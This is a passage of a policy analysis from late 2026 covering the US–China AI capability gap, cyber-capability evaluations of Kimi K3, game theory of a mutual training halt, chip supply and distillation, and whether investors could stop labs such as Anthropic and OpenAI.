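| Kimi K2.6, April 20 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0–6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 24 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5–10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 19 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2–6.0 |
| GLM-5.2, June 16 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9–8.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 16 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

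Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored slightly higher. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so the models may be equally capable, yet their lags behind the American frontier differ by more than two months. Few American models set records between June and November 2025, so a small difference in score over that period means a large difference in lag.

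CAISI's lag estimate also shrank between spring and summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

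A lag of this size is ordinary over a longer period. In an analysis of models from 2023 onward, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier of the ECI came from the United States.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had vanished

Kimi K3 seemed to break this pattern when Moonshot announced it on July 16. Axios reported that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). In Arena's text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts thought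 the model could narrow the gap to "weeks".

By Scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's own results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work. None tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

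Scaling01 then calculated the gap on two indexes. Kimi K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, which counts hard tests more fully. The model and the date were the same in both cases, so the choice of index alone roughly triples the gap.

The ECI figure is uncertain because Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are exact, a true score at the bottom of that range would mean a lag of up to eight months, and one at the top could mean a lag of under three months. A score at the top would support the claim that the American lead was smaller than in April, but not the claim that it had gone.

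Hacking ability bears more directly on security than website design does, and the British and American governments tested it within a week. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and asks it to turn each one into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

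Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models in the other test, which required breaking into a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary. They also estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

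A large gap in ability can be a short gap in time if the leader has just improved quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Yet CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. American models had improved very fast in the spring between those two releases.

### The forward-looking gap

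The backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the two gaps are equal. If the leader has sped up, the forward-looking gap is longer.

Scaling01 calculated how long Chinese developers would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations on April 7, 2026. The model has no official ECI score, but converting its score on Anthropic's own version of the index gives about 161. Scaling01 extended the trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers and found that Moonshot would reach 161 on December 23 (8.6 months after April 7) and Z.ai on December 31 (8.8 months). The trend for China as a whole gave a lag of 11 months.

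These forecasts are sensitive to small errors. Scaling01 started from a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch AI later raised to 157.3. At Moonshot's rate of 13.8 points a year, a model starting from the higher score would reach 161 in late October, about six and a half months after Mythos Preview. The 1.8-point correction is well inside the margin of error, yet it makes the projected date more than a month and a half earlier.

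Unreleased American models could make the true gap longer than either figure. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before outsiders did. Counting from that date adds six weeks to the forward-looking gap. Scaling01 argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back even stronger models, and GPT-6 Astra did come out in September. Scaling01 also argued that more thorough safety testing in American companies might add another month. But Chinese companies also use their models before releasing them, and outsiders rarely know when internal use began in either country.

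The effect also depends on how quickly a competitor publicly releases a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, on April 23. Anyone willing to pay could then use a model at roughly the level of Mythos Preview, 16 days after Anthropic's restricted launch. From then on, the restriction hid very little of the American lead on this measure of general ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the autumn of 2026

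American companies released several strong models in September and October, while the large Chinese developers released mostly smaller, cheaper ones. By late October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index, as 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Then, on October 23, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with more post-training. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, lists its score as 55, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, which reduced the gap to three points. Opus 5.5 came out in September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was roughly one to two months behind on an index that favors Chinese strengths.

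By December 4, the gap had widened, with Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Kimi's own score had dropped to 46 or 47 although the model had not changed, so Artificial Analysis had presumably revised the index, which may explain part of the wider gap. EconoTimes also cites a newer measure, the Progress Index, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American model. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University gave a similar estimate of two to three months in China Daily in October.

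The lag is smallest when measured on the day of a Chinese release, because it then grows by a month every month until the next strong Chinese model appears. Kimi K3 was about five months behind in July. On September 1 it still had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model, but American models had reached that level six to seven months before. Two analysts who use the same index six weeks apart can therefore correctly report different gaps.

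The next hacking comparison will be harder to interpret because Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A low score on ExploitBench would no longer show what the company can build.

The warning of a nine-month gap is about the future. Ahmed links it to American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). EconoTimes reports that limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next large model into 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind when it appeared, the lag would reach nine months after a six-month wait for the next release, or 15 months after a year's wait, unless another Chinese developer released a better model first.

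## Would US–China parity make a halt impossible to agree?

According to the race argument against a halt, a leading country can stop on its own only while it has time to spare. Parity, meaning a gap too small to give the leader a usable advantage, removes that time. And because the United States and China do not trust each other enough to stop together, the argument goes, neither will stop once China draws level.

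The first two steps describe a short American pause fairly well, but the American lead has probably never been long enough to cover a halt. A halt has always needed both countries, so the argument depends on the third step. At that step, parity can make a joint halt easier to agree to, though it can also make the halt harder to monitor and enforce.

### How much time a lead buys

Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to describe a solo pause in which the leading developer slows down, spends the time on safety and resumes before anyone overtakes it. The leading Chinese models of mid-2026 trailed the American ones by four to ten months, so the United States could have paused for about that long, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers slowed down as they ran out of American ideas to copy.

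Safety work may need much more time. Carlsmith thinks a well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years, and Barnett and Scher think a halt could last decades. The gap between US and Chinese models never exceeded 14 months in Epoch AI's data, but those data start in 2023, and the gap may have been longer before then. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. If they were right, the United States could once have paused for a few years without falling behind, but it lost that option well before anyone spoke of parity.

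The size of the lead hardly matters for a halt with no fixed end. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks that if the leading country halted alone, the halt would most likely fail, because the second country would catch up and then continue as before.

The longest pause the US could take alone therefore shrinks by roughly a month for each month of lead it loses, rather than disappearing suddenly at parity. It lengthens again when the lead grows, as happened in the autumn of 2026 when new American models pulled away from China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

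A country can also stop without having a lead, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race. It might refuse to take part in risking humanity's destruction, or hope to reduce the pressure on others to race. But the countries still racing would keep creating the danger.

### When racing pays and when restraint does

Whether distrust rules out a joint stop depends on what each side would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both held back. In a stag hunt, each side does better by matching the other, whether that means racing or holding back. Carlsmith argues that people too readily assume AI is a prisoner's dilemma.

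Suppose a government values a future led by its own country at 100, a shared future at 60, a future led by its rival at 20, and human extinction at 0. The last column of the table uses the extinction risks from Carlsmith's example (50% if the government's country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes). The middle column uses risks a tenth as high. Both columns assume that if both countries race, each has an even chance of winning.

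| What the two countries do | Your expected value if racing is fairly safe | Your expected value if racing is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 59 | 54 |
| You race, the rival holds back | 95 | 50 |
| You hold back, the rival races | 19 | 8 |
| Both race | 57 | 29 |

If racing is fairly safe, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 95 instead of 59 against a rival that holds back, and 57 instead of 19 against one that races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would do slightly better if both held back (59 each instead of 57), but only an agreement with inspections or penalties could bring that about.

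If racing is very dangerous, a country that breaks a mutual stop lowers its own payoff from 54 to 50. This makes the situation a stag hunt, in which a stop can last as long as each side believes the other will keep to it.

The values are invented, but they show what the switch depends on. A mutual stop holds by itself when 60 × (1 − *s*) is greater than 100 × (1 − *r*), where *s* is the risk if nobody rushes and *r* is the risk if one country races alone. With *s* at 10%, *r* has to exceed 46%. If the government valued a shared future at 90 instead of 60, *r* would only have to exceed 19%. Governments can therefore move toward a stable stop if they come to fear AI more, or if they come to fear each other less and so value a shared future more.

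Both governments have to come to see racing as very dangerous, because if only one does, and its rival races regardless, it still does better by racing too (29 against 8). Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a two-way race may be more dangerous than a one-way race because two hasty projects can fail in different ways. If that raised the risk in the last column to more than about 87%, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that raced.

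### Why equality could help a deal

In the table, the two countries are evenly matched. If one of them would instead win a race nine times out of ten, and both think racing is fairly safe, the stronger country expects 87 from a race and 59 from a stop, so it has no reason to sign. The weaker one expects only 26 from a race. At parity, the leader would expect 57 from a race, just below the value of a stop. If both think racing is very dangerous, even the stronger country prefers to stop (54 against 46), so parity matters most when governments are not very afraid of a race.

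A country that leads in AI also has more secrets to lose from an agreement than one without a lead. Carlsmith expects a workable agreement to need some way of approving new models once they are safe enough. Inspectors would have to see how a developer built its model, and the United States would assume that anything Chinese inspectors saw would reach Chinese labs. The leading country would in effect be giving up its lead in algorithms.

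A country that is clearly behind has a reason to cheat, because an agreement that froze everyone in place would leave it behind for good, and a secret project might be its only way to catch up. But if it is far behind, catching up takes a long time, which gives other countries time to notice. A nearly level rival could break out much faster, which is the danger in Gan's model. So parity leaves inspectors less time to catch a violation, even though it makes an agreement easier to sign.

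Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues instead that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the American lead is large, and that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It predicts that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

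These pressures are plausible, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors. A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. The paper recommends tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It does not recommend a slowdown, though Anthropic's chief executive called for pacing four months later. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, warns that if everyone races to gain a lead that they can later use to slow down, the lead may not give them much time.

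Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration sought AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). This offers some support for the idea that parity makes the leading country more willing to negotiate. But the account flatters China, and the timing fits only loosely. Trump and Xi had already discussed AI regulation in May, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) notes, two months before Kimi K3 made the American lead look so small.

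### Chinese models are close, but Chinese chips are not

China's AI models are only months behind those of the United States, but China remains far behind in the hardware used to produce them. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The ratio can halve even if Huawei's output doesn't fall, because Nvidia's is growing so fast. Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that tighter US export restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

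China is short of advanced chips partly because it cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and its firms cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, was then the best AI chip China could buy under license, and Chinese firms had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was defending American policy, so his estimate is not neutral, but it is consistent with the roadmap figures.

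Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with foreign chips. Anthropic's paper lists the routes:

- **Smuggling:** US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China.
- **Banned chips:** DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that US law bars from sale to China, according to US government and media reports.
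- **Offshore data centers:** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models in Southeast Asia, which was possible because export law covered the sale of chips but not remote use of them.

In mid-November, the US Commerce Department restricted chips in overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

At least one Chinese model suggests that China can do without American hardware. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, LongCat was among the top three models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a model trained on Chinese chips can attract many users, but not that LongCat was near the frontier, because OpenRouter's rankings measure use, which depends on price as well as ability.

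Gul also counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and concludes that China has no single point of failure. This is true of labs, so a halt that relied on persuading individual companies would be very difficult. Gul's conclusion is much less true of chips, which all of these companies get from the same few sources.

Parity in chips would therefore matter more for a halt than parity in models. As long as the most advanced chips come from American designs and from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, the United States and its allies can limit how much compute China adds. If China built its own full supply chain, the United States and its allies would lose that power, and a halt would depend entirely on China's consent. Export controls give China a reason to build that supply chain. Anthropic answers that China was spending heavily on chips before the controls began and that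 there is little evidence China will challenge the American lead.

### States outside an agreement

Even if the United States and China both stopped, a third country might not. The MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that one reckless project could undo everyone else's caution. Its answer is that a coalition of the chip-making countries could restrain the others without their consent. (The coalition would need Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as the two great powers.)

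Under the plan, members would stop selling AI chips and chip-making machines to outsiders, whose stock would gradually shrink as chips wore out and became obsolete. Members would gather their own chips into monitored sites so that nobody abroad could rent them for a secret training run. They would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or join banned research anywhere, because a few experts who moved abroad could help an outside project a great deal. The coalition would give countries that joined access to its computers for approved uses. It would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, then impose sanctions, and in the extreme case resort to sabotage or destroy their hardware.

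Carlsmith's figures give an idea of how long this could hold. They rest on other researchers' estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to match a leader that has stopped. An outsider with a hundredth needs 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. But the halving time could be as short as five months or as long as 14, so the outsider with a tenth of the compute could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, because fewer people would be working on it and they would have less compute for experiments, though AI that does research could speed it up again.

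A coalition would therefore have some years to find and stop an outsider, provided it kept chips scarce. The team concedes that the task gets harder the longer governments wait, because algorithms and hardware improve.

MIRI's historical examples are less reassuring. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as ways to deal with a country that defies the rules, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has survived that, but by MIRI's reasoning it could not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence, so a coalition against AI would need a better record than the one against nuclear weapons.

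The plan also depends on China being a member, because the problem of outsiders is manageable mainly if the two largest powers have already agreed. The team says that if China joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Otherwise, the coalition would be threatening sabotage against a nuclear power that has its own factories and about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

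### How much does China borrow from the American frontier?

The race argument depends on China continuing to advance if the United States stopped. That is less certain if much of the progress in Chinese models comes from American ones.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around regional bans and spread their requests over many accounts and providers to avoid detection. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development, and say it shortens their timelines and cuts their costs.

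The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot probably used this data only in the last stage of training.

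Beijing called such accusations baseless and American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reports a US official's account of a less combative private meeting in Chengdu in July. The official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing concrete.

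The review describes a small-scale example of distillation, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University translated about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to build 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. A team can pay for a difficult answer once and use it many times. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to use American models.

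Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi K3's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models.

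An American halt on training would leave existing American models running. Chinese developers could keep learning from those models until their own were about as capable, so a halt would do little to slow them at first. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from. They would also miss out on better American tools. The security agencies say MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write and improve its own software. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

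China would therefore probably slow down after catching up, but nobody has measured by how much. Chinese companies might move people from copying to original research once there was nothing left to copy. The American crackdown on distillation could provide some evidence, because Chinese models should fall further behind if they depend on the technique. But Washington is tightening chip controls at the same time, so a wider gap could be due to either measure.

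A solo American halt would probably delay the most capable systems, but China would take the lead after some months. People who mainly fear superintelligence might accept that tradeoff, but those who mainly fear Chinese power would not.

### What Beijing and Washington have said

China's leaders have publicly asked for more cooperation on AI than the Trump administration wants. According to China's account, Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, which should stay "always under human control" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi again called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

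Neither leader has proposed a limit on training. A country can endorse "human control" while building larger models as fast as it can, and the country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint. Chinese companies do not seem greatly alarmed either. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, though a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about the risks. On this evidence, both governments still act as if racing were fairly safe.

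The US and China have agreed on some modest steps. In September they set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not explain what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

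These agreements came in the same months as the distillation advisory, new chip controls and a spying scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. The two governments have kept talking despite their distrust, but they have not yet tried to agree on anything that would require inspectors. Their next chance is in December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

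## Do AI companies still depend on investors who could refuse to pay?

A company that spends more than it earns needs someone else to cover the difference. Some people conclude that investors could stop frontier AI training by refusing to pay. On this view, investors lose that power once a company's revenue pays for its training.

By late 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered its training costs, while OpenAI still needed tens of billions of dollars a year in outside funding. This matters less for a halt than it seems, because investors have hardly ever tried to slow a lab for safety reasons, and refusing to fund one would more often have shrunk its training runs than ended them.

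### When does a company stop needing investors?

The money a company must raise in a given year is:

outside cash needed = training and research compute + inference + staff and other costs − revenue

A company can need outside cash even if each of its models makes a profit. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion the next year, after running costs. That year the company also trains a successor for $3 billion, so it is $1 billion short. If the successor also earns twice its training cost, it brings in $6 billion in the third year, but the next model costs $9 billion, so the shortfall grows to $3 billion.

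If each model earns *m* times its cost and each successor costs *g* times as much, the shortfall is (*g* − *m*) times the cost of the last model. The company stops needing investors once *g* is no larger than *m*. It can reach that point by earning more from each model or by increasing training spending more slowly.

The second option limits what investors can do. If they refuse to pay in the second year, the company still has $2 billion, enough for a training run that costs twice as much as its first. Better algorithms also get more out of each dollar. The company would fall behind its plans and perhaps its rivals, but it would still train a more capable model, which is what a halt is supposed to prevent. Investors can stop a company only while it has little revenue, or if it has promised to pay out more than it earns.

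"Revenue covers training" can mean three things:

- **Last model:** After the cost of running the models, revenue has repaid what the company spent to train them. The company in the example passes.
- **Next model:** Revenue also covers the compute for the successor that the company is training now. The company in the example fails.
- **All spending:** Revenue covers staff and everything else as well, so the company needs no outside cash.

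### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its accounts for the first time in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) details those results. The compute figures below come from totals and ratios in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the investment research site Sacra.

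| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Staff and other costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic has almost certainly passed the first threshold, though it does not publish the cost of individual models. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) estimates that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023. At fourfold annual growth, it would have spent about $7 billion in 2025. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent only $2.4 billion on serving customers. The remaining $13.9 billion is about twice its estimated compute spending for all of 2025.

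Anthropic has also passed the second threshold. Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the same six months. That figure can't be quite right, because Anthropic's total compute expense was only $8.945 billion. It probably includes researchers' pay, but $13.9 billion covers either amount. In the third quarter, revenue was still 1.72 times the cost of all compute, including training and inference.

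The third threshold depends on which costs count. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months was about $1.3 billion. But some of its costs use no cash, such as staff pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares. Whether investors can stop a company depends on its cash, and Tully calculates that Anthropic took in $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so by that measure it needed no outside money in that period.

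Anthropic's $104 billion loss for the nine months has almost no bearing on whether it still depends on investors. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that $94.3 billion of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and similar contracts. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these lenders became more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though nobody pays any cash.

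Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs far more than booking it years ahead. It chose to do this to grow faster. A company close to the third threshold can choose each quarter whether to keep its spending within its revenue.

### The bills still to come

Anthropic's revenue covers its current bills, but the company has committed to much larger ones. Its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total $895.4 billion over the next two decades, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

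Anthropic cannot cancel much of the spending it has committed to. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the first version of the prospectus, of which $441 billion (70%) is non-cancellable. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline, which pays for its leased planes whether or not anyone buys the seats.

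If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, its revenue must grow about 41% a quarter to keep pace. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, and Anthropic expects growth to slow. The company could therefore drop back below the second or third threshold in 2027 and need investors again, unless it slows its spending.

These contracts also give a company a strong reason to resist anything that reduces its sales, because it must pay for its data centers however much it sells. A halt on training alone would do less financial harm, since Anthropic could use the same chips to run its existing models if enough customers wanted them.

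### OpenAI still needs outside money

OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. At the end of November its revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below target, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion.

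*OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned, and another $40 billion in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

OpenAI is clearly far from the third threshold and has probably not passed the second. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion and its costs at about $23.5 billion. OpenAI's revenue could have covered all its compute only if it spent at least $13.5 billion that quarter on everything else, almost twice as much as Anthropic did. Without a breakdown of training and inference costs, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's last models have paid for themselves.

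This makes OpenAI the best current test of what investors can do. It had aimed to raise $30 billion, cut the target to $20 billion, and had secured about $11 billion by November 6, according to 虎嗅网. The full $20 billion would cover only half the cash it expects to use next year. *“钱”途未卜？* (卓 and 陈, 2026) reports that the fundraising trouble also complicates OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public in 2027.

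If OpenAI could raise no more outside money, it would have to cut its costs roughly in half to live on $50 billion a year. It would surely train smaller models than it now plans to and might not be able to pay for all the data centers it has ordered, but it could still have more to spend on compute than it did a year or two ago. If it went bankrupt instead, its creditors would want to sell its models and computing contracts to the highest bidder, probably another AI developer.

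Investors are hesitating for commercial reasons. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stalled growth to a model customers disliked. GPT-6.2 received 5.9% of spending on models through APIs (the paid connections that software developers use), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release.

Customers did more to slow OpenAI in two months than investors had in years. As a company comes to rely on revenue instead of investment, the power to refuse payment shifts from investors to customers. At Anthropic, about 11,900 large customers supply 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. They can leave quickly, but they leave for a better or cheaper model, so their money goes to a competitor.

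### What the Anthropic IPO changed

Anthropic raised about $91.6 billion, before fees, from the public in November (Anthropic, 2026). It sold a further $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

A shareholder who loses confidence can sell their shares to someone else but can't get this money back from the company. A lender, by contrast, has to be repaid by a certain date and can attach conditions to the loan.

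Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With the new money, it could have paid its third-quarter operating expenses for almost four years without earning anything. The commitments described above would shorten that considerably, but investors who wanted to stop Anthropic by withholding money would still have needed to do so before 2026.

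A falling share price would make raising money more expensive. At the IPO the market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, so raising another $50 billion would have meant increasing the number of shares by 3.3%. At half that price, the increase would have been 6.7%. Existing shareholders would dislike the extra dilution, but it would not stop a company that thought the next model was worth the cost. The price would have to fall much further, or buyers disappear, before this became a serious constraint.

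Public shareholders did gain some rights. They get regular accounts and can sue if the company misleads them. They also get votes, but those votes count for little, as Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes plain:

- A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.
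- Business partners mostly hold shares with no votes at all.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public good alongside profit. Together these rules keep shareholders from forcing the company either to stop or to carry on. If the founders wanted to give up revenue to slow down, ordinary shareholders could not outvote them.

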